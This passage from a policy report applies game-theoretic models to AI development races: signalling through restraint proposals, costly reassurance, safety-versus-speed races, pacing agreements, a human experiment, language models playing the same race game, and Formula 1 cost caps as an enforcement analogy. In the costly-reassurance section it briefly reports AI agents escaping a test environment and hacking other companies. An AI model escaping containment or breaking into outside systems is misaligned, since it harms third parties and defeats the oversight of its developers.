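### When an offer of restraint looks like weakness

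A proposal to slow down also conveys information about the developer making it. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and racing costs each of them 20. Each knows whether it is strong or weak, but not whether its rival is, and three-quarters of developers are weak. Equally matched developers split the prize evenly, while a strong developer facing a weak one gets 80 and leaves it 20. After costs, racing gives each developer 30 if they are equally matched. Otherwise, the strong one gets 60 and the weak one gets 0.

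| | Against a weak rival | Against a strong rival | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong developer | 60 | 30 | 52.5 |
| Weak developer | 30 | 0 | 22.5 |

If two developers agree not to race and split the prize evenly, each gets 50. A weak developer wants this agreement and a strong one doesn't, so others can infer that a developer proposing it is weak. If only half of all developers were weak, a strong one would expect 45 from racing. It would then propose the agreement too, and others could infer nothing from the proposal.

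An agreement that takes account of strength can prevent more races than an even split. Suppose each developer privately tells a neutral party whether it is strong, and both accept the result as binding. If both say they are weak, they get 50 each. If only one says it is strong, it gets 61 and the other gets 39. If both say they are strong, they race. A weak developer then expects 47.25 if it tells the truth and 45.75 if it lies. A strong one expects 53.25, slightly more than from racing. They race only when both are strong, which happens about 6% of the time, compared with 44% if an even split were the only offer.

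The neutral party can't eliminate the remaining races, because if two developers that claimed to be strong could split the prize without racing, every weak developer would claim to be strong.

States have similar reasons to hide their true strength before they negotiate. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) reviews two models of this. In Andrew Kydd's model, states that others believe are weak tend to arm in secret to get better terms. In Meirowitz's model, states keep their capabilities private for the same reason, even when doing so makes war more likely.

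When a leading developer calls for limits, outsiders may suspect that it wants to lock in its position. They may also suspect someone who is behind of wanting time to catch up. They could have suspected this of Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and announced a new AI company within months.

The limit a developer proposes is better evidence of its motives than its support for slowing down in general. In the all-pay auction, a freeze at existing spending favoured the leader and a common ceiling favoured the follower. A leader that proposes a freeze, or a follower that proposes a common ceiling, may just be pursuing its own interest. Self-interest less easily explains why a follower would propose a freeze or a leader would propose a mild common ceiling.

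Recent statements are mostly too general for this test. Axios reported that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Rivals could see this as a call from a follower, since Anthropic was behind in computing power by OpenAI's figures, or equally as a call from a leader, since its Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The employees' petition that summer was less open to either reading, because more than 1,200 people from several rival companies signed it and so it didn't single out any company as weak.

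### Giving something up to prove good faith

Rivals also need to know whether a developer that proposes restraint will keep its word. Kydd and other political scientists have studied costly reassurance, in which a party shows this by giving something up first. The two payoff tables from the beginning of the report illustrate how it works. A developer that believes hurried work is dangerous gets 5 if both sides hold back and 1 if both build, so its rival's trust is worth 4 to it. A developer that doesn't believe in the danger and plans to cheat gets 6 if it builds while its rival holds back and 3 if both build, so trust is worth only 3 to it. A sacrifice of between 3 and 4 therefore proves good faith, because only the sincere developer would make it.

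Winning trust this way leaves the sincere developer with 1.9 after a sacrifice of 3.1, when it could have had 5 if its rival had believed it from the start. The signal fails if the gain from cheating is too large. If a developer that built alone got 8 instead of 6, trust would be worth 5 to the cheat and 4 to the sincere developer, so the cheat would make any sacrifice that the sincere developer would. Developers may be in this situation if they expect a head start of a few months to be decisive.

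A gesture is more useful if it burdens a cheat more than an honest developer. A developer that invites inspectors in loses some privacy if it is honest and its chance to cheat if it isn't. A deposit that it loses if it breaks the agreement works in much the same way.

Costly acts can be hard to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, and Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. The pause presumably cost OpenAI money, but a company with no interest in restraint would also have wanted to prevent a repeat. Anthropic probably gave up revenue by restricting access to Mythos, but it could still use the model itself, so rivals had little reason to conclude that it was slowing down.

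If a developer cancels a data centre to show its rivals good faith, its investors may conclude that it is short of money or ideas. Inspection carries less of this risk, because inspectors who check that a developer is keeping to a limit could also confirm how good its models are.

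## When racing endangers everyone and rivals cannot see each other clearly

In the contests described so far, a rival could at worst lose its money. Hurried AI development might also cause a disaster that ruins winners and losers alike, which gives each developer a selfish reason to slow down. This reason may not be strong enough, because a developer that speeds up gets all the benefit of its better chance of winning, while its rivals share the extra danger. Some developers may also be willing to slow down only if the others do, and they often can't tell whether the others have.

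### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early formal model of the problem. Several teams race to build AI. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the safety level the winner chose. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get $1-e$, where $e$ (for "enmity") measures how much they mind losing. If it isn't, everyone gets 0.

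When two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just under $s-0.2$, where $s$ is the leader's level. Winning is worth about $s-0.2$ to the follower and conceding is worth $s(1-e)$, where $e$ measures how bad it is to lose. The leader can deter the follower only by keeping $s$ at or below $0.2/e$. At that limit, the leader's AI has a 20% chance of being safe if losing is as bad as a disaster ($e=1$), and a 50% chance if $e$ is 0.4.

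Knowing who is ahead makes this race more dangerous. Let each team's capability be a random number between 0 and 1, with $e=1$. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. If both capabilities are public, the winner's safety level equals its lead, which averages one-third, so disaster follows two-thirds of the time. A team with a big lead can choose more safety, but not enough to offset the cuts to safety when teams are closely matched.

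### More rivals, and a prize worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

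There is also a critical number of firms above which they keep racing even though the winner should expect to lose by building AGI. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to a firm that builds it safely, every firm loses 100 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 60% whoever builds it. A firm that builds AGI then gets −20 on average, but a firm whose rival builds it gets −60, so each firm would still rather win. All the firms would be better off if nobody built it, so this is the case where they have the most to gain from an agreement.

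Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer because firms can spend more on safety as well as on capability, according to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A cap on all computing would then delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it came. A cap on capability research alone might avoid this, if inspectors could distinguish it from safety research.

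### What a common rule might achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the gap between racing and coordination. Gan considers three labs progressing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slowly gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability. A disaster at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, and a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of a commercial prize.

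Under a rule that binds all three labs, the only cost of another month of delay is that they get their money later, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month. They accept the delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, so it would need a reduction of 0.75 points. It would also fall behind two rivals, which raises the requirement to 8.3 points.

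| | Computing used for capability research | Time taken | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs decide alone, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The racing figures are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed. At that strength, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The results therefore show how strong rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, but they don't show whether real rivalry is that strong.

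How much of the danger comes from the contest also depends on whether labs already count all the danger they create. Removing the contest alone closes about 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but it closes only 39% of the original gap once labs count all that danger. The contest and the labs' failure to count the full danger make each other worse, so a policy that dealt with either would help a great deal.

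Safety requirements without a speed limit work less well. If all labs had to spend 25% of their computing on safety instead of 5%, they would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed.

Both models allow rivals to respond when one company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model with three roughly equal labs, the other two slow down a little if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's other business and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times, so rivals don't respond to a small slowdown and only partly match a large one.

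Publishing every research finding immediately would also remove the race in Gan's model, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out. Even a few months' delay gives the publishing lab a head start, which restores some of the incentive to race.

### What divides the prisoner's dilemma from the assurance game

Analysts disagree about whether a developer would break an agreement that its rivals kept (a prisoner's dilemma) or keep it too (an assurance game). Axios has described AI labs as in a prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is similarly pessimistic. It argues that even the risk of an enormous catastrophe deters neither side, because the harm would hit both and so cancels out of each side's decision about when to deploy its AI.

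*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects this description and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that racing isn't in the interest of even powerful states, because it greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and the winner might not dominate the losers.

A small example shows where these analyses part ways. Two developers share a market worth 100. If both hold back, there is no danger and each gets 50. If only one races, it wins a share $w$ of the market, but with probability $d$ a disaster leaves both with nothing. Racing against a rival that holds back is worth $100w(1-d)$, which is more than 50 only if

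$$d < 1-\frac{1}{2w}$$

With $w$ at 80%, a developer will break the agreement if the danger is below 37.5%, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 37.5%, a developer would rather hold back if its rival does. The game is then an assurance game, provided that the developer would still race if its rival raced. It would if a second racer adds no danger, because holding back against a racing rival is then worth $20(1-d)$ and racing is worth $50(1-d)$. The danger cancels out of the comparison, as it does in *Strategic Preemption*. A developer would hold back regardless of what its rival did only if a second racer made disaster much more likely. For example, if a lone racer creates a 40% chance of disaster, two would have to create more than 76%.

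Whether danger deters a lone racer depends on how much danger it adds and how much it would win. If it would take the whole market, a 50% chance of disaster is needed to deter it. If it would take only 60%, a 17% chance is enough. *Against Racing to AGI* gives reasons to think the danger is larger and the gain smaller, both of which favor restraint. Someone who thinks that losing means subjugation, or that a careful leader adds little danger, will see a prisoner's dilemma. The cancellation argument is persuasive when a rival is already racing and cannot be stopped, but much less so when both sides could still hold back.

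### Where two companies would stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two companies would push a dangerous technology before stopping. Both advance at the same speed, and a company that stops can't start again. The danger comes from developing the technology, not using it, so it ends when both have stopped.

Carrying on for another month raises all of a company's future profits by some percentage, but it also risks losing all of them. The company therefore stops once the growth in profits no longer exceeds the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes:

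$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(t_i,t_j)}{\partial t_i} \le \lambda(t_i)$$

Here $\pi$ is company $i$'s profit, $t_i$ and $t_j$ are how far it and its rival have advanced, and $\lambda$ is the hazard. The left-hand side holds $t_j$ fixed, so the company counts as a gain the customers it would take from its rival. If both advance further, neither takes customers from the other, and both have run the extra risk for a smaller gain than they expected.

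If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where this condition first holds for two companies that are tied. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, having no reason to continue, will stop too. The leading company also goes at least as far as it would if its rival had made no progress.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples illustrates the distances. A company's market grows by 30% for each year of development, and a one-year lead gives it 73% of the customers. The hazard starts at 20% a year and rises by 40% a year (all at continuous rates). Their formulas give the stopping points, and adding up the hazard gives the chance of disaster.

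| | Leading company stops after | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Customers always divided equally | 1.0 years | 22% |
| Rivalry, earliest stop | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Rivalry, latest stop | 3.5 years | 78% |

So even with perfect visibility, rivalry can more than triple the risk. Stopping also reduces the danger less if existing models stay dangerous. Companies then compare the growth in profits with how fast the danger is rising, so a severe but steady danger would not stop them. Increasing that steady danger could even prolong the race, because companies that already expect disaster have less future profit to protect.

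### Late news and doubtful rivals

Companies may not learn of a rival's decision immediately. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops first loses customers until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. If companies learn of each other's decisions slowly enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If they learn quickly, each still wants the other to stop first, but they gain so little by waiting that they race only briefly past the stopping point.

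Delay alone may not be a serious obstacle. In another of the paper's examples, the hazard is 100% a year, the discount rate is 10%, and a company's profits rise by 50% a year with its own progress and fall by 25% with its rival's. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if news takes at least 15 years on average to arrive. But this assumes each company is certain the other would respond to the news.

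Now suppose a company thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", though a rival that didn't believe in the danger would behave the same way. Two companies that are both willing to stop can try to stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows.

Suppose each company in the example thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, or odds of 0.09 to 1. If the rival never stops, a company that stops is worse off by 0.44 years of current profit than if it had raced on. On the agreed date, a company can either stop as promised or race on until it has proof that its rival stopped. If the rival did stop, waiting for proof prolongs the danger. The middle column below shows the loss from this added danger multiplied by the odds, and the next column shows the gain from stopping first multiplied by the odds.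 A company stops only if the relevant figure is above 0.44.

| Average delay in news | Loss from waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.48 | 0.13 | They may stop together or race forever |
| 1 year | 0.28 | 0.32 | They race forever |
| 3 months | 0.10 | 0.58 | Stopping first can pay |

Cutting the delay from three years to one makes things worse, because proof that a rival has stopped then comes soon enough that each company prefers to wait for it. Since both wait, neither stops and there is never any proof. With a delay of three months, a company that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon enough to make the risk worthwhile.

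At a given delay, the outcome depends on how likely each company thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes two years on average to arrive, the companies always race when each puts that chance below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or race forever. Above 17%, two willing companies become steadily less likely to race forever, and at 50% the chance that they do is at most 4%. These thresholds are so low only because the example assumes a very high hazard, 100% a year. With a hazard of 60% a year, the companies would always race unless each put the chance of a willing rival at about 38% or more.

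Armstrong and his co-authors found that information about who is ahead makes a race more dangerous. By contrast, news that a rival has stopped usually helps. It does harm when it makes waiting attractive without making it worthwhile to stop first, and a penalty for missing the agreed date would reduce the temptation to wait.

### Keeping pace with safety

Pacing lets development continue at a slower speed, unlike the stopping in *Racing to Ruin*. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety work raises a threshold at a constant speed, and there is no danger while the leading company stays at or below it. If the leader goes above the threshold, the danger lasts until safety catches up, even if both companies pause.

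Each company's profits grow at a rate $\alpha$ when it advances at full speed, and shrink at a rate $\beta$ when its rival does. If both advance together, profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$. Suppose $\alpha-\beta$ is 10% a year, safety moves at half of full speed, companies discount the future at 12%, and the hazard is a constant $h$ a year whenever the leader is above the threshold.

Two companies that start level with safety and keep pace with it have profits growing at 5% a year and face no danger. For each dollar of current annual profit, pacing is worth

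$$\frac{1}{0.12-0.05} = 14.3$$

If they race, profits grow at 10%, but a disaster could end them at any time, so racing is worth

$$\frac{1}{0.12-0.10+h}$$

The two are equal at $h=0.05$, so joint pacing is better for both companies once the hazard exceeds 5% a year, which would mean a 39% chance of disaster over ten years of racing. Below 5%, both prefer to race and have no reason to want an agreement. The public may still want one, because the companies in this model count only their own lost profits, not the harm to others.

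If safety research moved faster, companies would accept slowing to its pace at a lower hazard. If it moved at 80% of their full speed, they would give up only a fifth of their growth by matching it, and the hazard at which they would accept doing so would fall from 5% to 2%.

### Preferring to pace and actually pacing

Above 5%, pacing is also an equilibrium, because a company that broke away would start a race that it likes less than pacing. But racing can be an equilibrium too. Against a rival that always races, a company that slows down gives up its lead and avoids the danger only until the rival overtakes it. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds the growth the company sacrifices, which is $(1-0.5)\alpha = 0.5\alpha$.

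The 10% joint growth rate doesn't determine $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 30% and $\beta$ is 20%, racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of 15% a year. If profits depend more on rank, with $\alpha$ at 60% and $\beta$ at 50%, that limit rises to 30%. These companies could be stuck racing at six times the hazard at which both would start to prefer pacing. In this range they are in an assurance game, and an agreement could help just by giving each a reason to expect the other's restraint.

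How far the companies are already ahead of safety also matters. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year and two level companies are above the threshold. Pausing until safety catches up slows their growth and leaves them exposed to the hazard while they wait. By the paper's formulas, both would rather keep racing if safety needed more than about 4.3 years to catch up. An agreement that would have suited them earlier may therefore no longer suit them.

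Companies also use new models internally before they release them. In an extension of the paper, each company sees only its rival's released models, which lag behind the internal ones by a fixed period. A company that cheats can race for that long before its rival notices, and the lead it builds is permanent. Pacing therefore holds only if the lag is short enough.

| Hazard a year | Racing is worth | Pacing is worth | Longest lag, $\alpha$ = 30% | Longest lag, $\alpha$ = 60% |
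|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16.7 | 14.3 | Pacing fails at any lag | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 6% | 12.5 | 14.3 | 1.4 years | 6.5 months |
| 10% | 8.3 | 14.3 | 7.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 4.5 | 14.3 | Pacing holds at any lag | 7.6 years |

Secrecy does the most harm when companies only slightly prefer pacing to racing and profits depend heavily on rank. A gap of a few months between training a model and releasing it could then be enough to undo an agreement. An outside evaluator who reported on unreleased models would shorten the delay before rivals learn about them. This would make pacing easier to sustain but wouldn't guarantee it, because racing is also an equilibrium no matter how long the delay is.

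All of these thresholds depend on numbers that nobody knows. Companies that privately estimate the hazard at 3% and 8% would disagree about whether they were in a race worth stopping, even if each understood the other's incentives perfectly. The models also treat each company as a single decision-maker, but real companies have investors, managers and researchers who may see the danger differently.

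### People in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play rival companies in two-player races, and 340 finished. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

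Winners who had chosen Unsafe in any round risked losing all their earnings, while losers faced no such risk. The probability of loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had only a one in ten chance of keeping their earnings.

Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter. Neither prediction held up. People did choose Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. (The caption to one of their charts has this the wrong way round, but their test statistics and regressions agree on the direction.)

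Further, unplanned analysis suggested that players were reacting to each other. A player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had roughly twice the odds of choosing it next. This held in every version of the analysis that included the opponent's last move, and it looks like how people behave in an assurance game when they have lost confidence in the other side. The link may not be causal, since earlier rounds influenced both players.

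The evidence on falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was only just statistically significant, and not significant when the researchers left out the player's choice in the opening round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, those further ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose it again.

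The experiment also differs from the models above. Each player risked only their own winnings, so the results can't show how people respond to a shared danger. Players could see each other's moves and progress throughout, so nobody had to guess whether a rival was holding back.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game, with 60 players per model, and compared their choices with those of the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe at very different rates.

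| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Although GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, no single factor predicted its choices well, whereas people's choices depended mostly on what the opponent had just done. Claude Sonnet 5 also responded mainly to the opponent, and GPT-5-nano mainly to the gap between the players. People differed from one another much more than most of the models did across repeated runs.

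In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But the pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks: it then chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the seven models in the comparison. In another trial, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. When P meant safe, changing the story around the game shifted the rate of unsafe choices by up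 to 34 percentage points, but when Q meant safe, it made no difference.

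## How sport enforces spending limits

Players in the experimental AI race could not agree to hold back, and nobody would have punished them for breaking such an agreement. Professional sports teams make such agreements and have ways to enforce them. A team's reward depends almost entirely on its rank, and many leagues limit what each team may spend to improve it. Formula 1 motor racing is the closest case to AI because its teams compete largely by developing technology and its rules limit both their spending and their computing power.

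An earlier attempt in Formula 1 failed. In 2009 the governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), proposed a limit of £40 million a year, and most of the leading teams threatened to set up a rival championship. The FIA gave way, and the teams agreed among themselves to restrict staff numbers and outside spending. They couldn't agree on how to enforce these restrictions, and in 2011 Ferrari and Red Bull left the teams' association. The present limit, known as the cost cap, took effect in 2021, and the FIA enforces it with accountants and penalties. The timing also helped, because the pandemic had just cut the teams' income. They lowered the planned limit from $175 million to $145 million before the first season.

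### What the cost cap covers

The cap fell to $140 million in 2022 and $135 million in 2023, stayed there (plus inflation) until 2025, and rose to $215 million for 2026. According to *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?* (Barretto, 2026), the rise is roughly neutral because the new cap includes costs that were previously excluded, such as the yearly depreciation of equipment. Barretto writes for the sport's own website, but a recent penalty allows a rough check of this claim. Williams overspent by £627,000 in 2025, or 0.48% of the cap, according to Formula 1's *FIA confirm Williams’ minor 2025 Cost Cap overspend breach*. That implies a cap of about £131 million, compared with £170 million in 2026, so the accounting changes have to explain a rise of about 30%, rather than the 59% that the dollar figures suggest.

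The cap applies to what makes the car faster, mainly research, design, manufacture and most of the staff. The FIA's *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026) exempt the pay of drivers and the three other highest-paid employees, as well as marketing, property, legal work and travel to races. Teams can therefore shift spending to exempt items. A rich team that can't hire another 200 engineers under the cap can still outbid its rivals for a driver or a chief designer.

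Other rules deal with ways of hiding costs. A team owned by a car manufacturer could have a sister company do work for it cheaply, so the FIA counts that work at the contract price or at fair value, whichever is higher. Until 2026 teams could also divide an employee's pay between Formula 1 and other projects. Now, with a few exceptions, the whole salary counts if the employee spends any time on Formula 1. Teams in countries with high wages, such as Audi in Switzerland, get an allowance because the same money hires fewer people there.

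Each team files its figures every year with a report from its auditor. The team principal, chief executive, finance chief, technical director and ultimate owner must each sign a declaration that the figures are complete. The FIA can penalise them personally for signing a declaration they should have known was false. Teams must keep their records, including staff emails, for five years. They can also report rivals they suspect of breaking the rules.

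Engine makers have a separate cap, $190 million for 2026. New manufacturers could spend an extra $10 million in each of 2023 and 2024 and $5 million in 2025, and manufacturers whose engines turn out slow can spend more to catch up. Barretto credits the cap and the new engine design with bringing Honda back and attracting Audi and Ford. A limit on each competitor's spending can therefore raise the number of competitors, as it did in the Brazilian mayoral elections, so the sport's total spending may fall by much less than each team's.

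### Less testing for the winners

The FIA also limits how much teams may use wind tunnels and computer simulations to test the flow of air over their cars. The better a team is doing, the less it may test. The FIA's *Operational Regulations* (2026) divide the year into six periods of about eight weeks and set these limits for each period.

| Championship position | Share of baseline | Wind-tunnel runs | New designs simulated | Processor cores running non-stop |
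|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 224 | 1,400 | 1,040 |
| 5th | 90% | 288 | 1,800 | 1,340 |
| 7th | 100% | 320 | 2,000 | 1,490 |
| 10th or lower, or a new team | 115% | 368 | 2,300 | 1,710 |

The last column is a conversion. The FIA measures computing in allocation hours:

$$\frac{\text{cores}\times\text{seconds}\times\text{clock speed in GHz}}{3600}$$

The baseline is 6 million of these units per eight-week period, enough to run about 1,490 cores continuously at 3 GHz. In the first half of the year, a team's limit depends on where it finished last season, and in the second half on its current position.

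This formula counts processor cycles, so a team with better chips could do more useful work within the same allowance. The FIA therefore requires that any processor a team uses be available to the other teams too. It doesn't yet allow graphics chips, though it plans to from 2028. The separate limit on new designs also prevents teams from using faster hardware to try more of them. However, the computing limit applies only to the step that solves the airflow equations, so teams can use as much computing as they can afford to prepare simulations and analyse the results, including with machine learning.

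Teams report their testing within two weeks of the end of each period and keep time-stamped images of every wind-tunnel run. A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess from its allowance in later periods. In the FIA's example, a team that makes 325 runs when its limit is 320 may make only 270 in the next period. If a run is worth the same in either period, a team gains from cheating only when the chance of detection is below one in ten.

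Teams have also agreed to postpone work. In 2023, they accepted a ban until January 2025 on wind-tunnel work and airflow simulation for cars designed to the new 2026 technical rules (Cooper, 2023, *FIA formalises ban on 2026 F1 aero testing*). The rules weren't final, but teams already knew enough to start. They had made a similar agreement before the previous major rule change, in 2022. Starting early would have given a team an advantage only while the others waited. Teams already had to report their testing, so the FIA needed few new procedures to enforce the date.

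### What happens to a team that overspends

Red Bull broke the Formula 1 cost cap in 2021, the cap's first year. It reported costs of £114.3 million, under the limit of £118.0 million. The FIA found that Red Bull had wrongly left out £5.6 million, including some catering, bonuses and travel. Including those costs put the team £1.86 million, or 1.6%, over the limit. Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty* adds that Red Bull had also mishandled a tax credit. With the credit treated correctly, the overspend would have been £433,000, or 0.37%.

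The FIA found no sign of bad faith and offered a settlement. Red Bull paid a $7 million fine, roughly three times the larger figure, and lost 10% of its testing allowance for a year. For a champion, that cut would reduce the share of the baseline from 70% to 63%, or from 224 to 202 tunnel runs per period under the 2026 limits. The fine did not come out of the team's spending allowance, so a rich owner could pay it without cutting work on the car, but the lost testing was harder to replace with money.

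Even so, it isn't clear that the penalty hurt Red Bull. The team won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, when the reduction applied for most of the season. It lost the 2024 teams' championship to McLaren with a car it had worked on during that period, but the loss may have had other causes. By settling, Red Bull avoided any risk of a points deduction, according to Motor Sport Magazine's *Red Bull hit with $7m fine and reduced aero testing*. Its driver Max Verstappen had won the 2021 title by eight points, so a deduction could have changed the result.

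The 2026 rules lower the threshold for a serious overspend from 5% to 2%, or $4.3 million. A team that reaches it must lose points in the teams' championship, and the FIA's independent judges can exclude it for a time. Red Bull's 1.6% overspend would still count as minor, and the FIA can still settle such cases without taking points. A team could in principle plan to overspend by just under 2%, although good faith was one of the FIA's reasons for settling with Red Bull.

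Financial checks are much slower than checks on testing. The FIA reviewed 2025 spending for eight months and announced its findings on 25 November 2026. Nine of the 11 teams had complied (Cadillac, which joined in 2026, had to file for the year before it entered). Alpine had made reporting errors but stayed under the cap. Williams had left out the cost of changing its company structure, and accepted a fine and a 1.5% cut in testing, or about five tunnel runs per period at the baseline. In a repeated contest, a delay of this length makes cheating more attractive. The FIA's power to deduct points from the season in which a team overspent partly offsets this, since the team can still lose a title it won by cheating.

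### Did the racing get closer?

The cap almost certainly reduced spending by the richest teams, though good figures are scarce. F1 Chronicle's *How Does The Formula 1 Cost Cap Regulate Team Spending?* puts their budgets before 2021 at more than $400 million a year. That figure may include drivers' pay and other costs that the cap exempts, so we can't subtract the cap from it to find the saving.

The cap's effect on competition is harder to determine. By the end of 2023, most teams apart from the dominant Red Bull were closely matched, which Motorsport Week's *FIA outline pros and cons to F1 cost cap* (2023) credits to both the cap and the new technical rules of 2022. The sliding scale for testing also dates from 2021. Because all three changes came within two seasons, a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

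In their master's thesis, *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance*, Foghsgaard and Nymand (2024) studied every race from 1998 to 2023 and found no evidence that the cap had made competition closer within races, within seasons or from one season to the next. They also warn that the 2022 rules obscure the cap's effect.

A longer study provides even less evidence about the cap. In *Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One*, Petróczy and Csató (2026) measured how far the finishing order differed from the starting order in all 1,125 races from 1950 to 2024. They found lasting changes in trend around 1965, 1981 and 1992, the first two at the time of major rule changes, and none since. But their main test needs at least 11 seasons on each side of a change, and the cap had been in force for only four by 2024. They also found that races have been more predictable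 in the last two decades than ever before, partly because cars now break down less often, which a spending limit would not change.

Petróczy and Csató also cite a study by Lee and colleagues, who found that lap times were closer together in 2022 than in 2021. The cap applied in both years, so this looks more like an effect of the technical rules, although a cap could take a season or two to affect the cars. A more informative study would compare teams that had to cut their budgets with teams already below the cap, since both groups faced the same technical rules.

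Under the cap, Red Bull won the teams' championship in 2022 and 2023, and McLaren, which had begun 2023 near the back, won it in 2024 and 2025. A follower can evidently catch up. But Nikolas Tombazis of the FIA told F1i that recovery can be "quite long and painful" for a team that is further back, because the cap limits how many upgrades it can make. Before 2021, a rich team could fix a bad car within months by spending more. Under the cap, the team with the best design when new rules begin may keep its lead for longer, although the sliding scale for testing works against this.

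### Salary caps and luxury taxes

American leagues mostly limit players' pay. The National Football League (NFL) has had a hard cap since 1994, which teams can't exceed by paying a fine. Players are due about 48% of the league's revenue, and the league divides that sum, less benefits, equally among the teams to set the cap, which was $279.2 million per team in 2025. The league has to approve every contract before it takes effect, so it can usually prevent overspending rather than punish it a year later. Teams can still pay out more cash than the cap in a given year, because they can pay a signing bonus at once but spread it over as many as five seasons in the accounts.

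The NFL's owners have enforced restraint even when no salary cap existed. Their agreement with the players left the 2010 season uncapped. Washington and Dallas loaded large payments into that year, which freed room under later caps. In 2012 the league took $36 million of future cap space from Washington and $10 million from Dallas, although neither had broken a written limit.

Major League Baseball instead has a luxury tax, which lets teams spend what they like but taxes the excess over a threshold, at a rate that reaches 110% for the biggest repeat offenders. In the all-pay auction with fines, the richer rival kept its advantage and paid part of its outlay as tax. The Los Angeles Dodgers fit that description. They paid about $103 million in tax for 2024 and won the World Series that year and in 2025.

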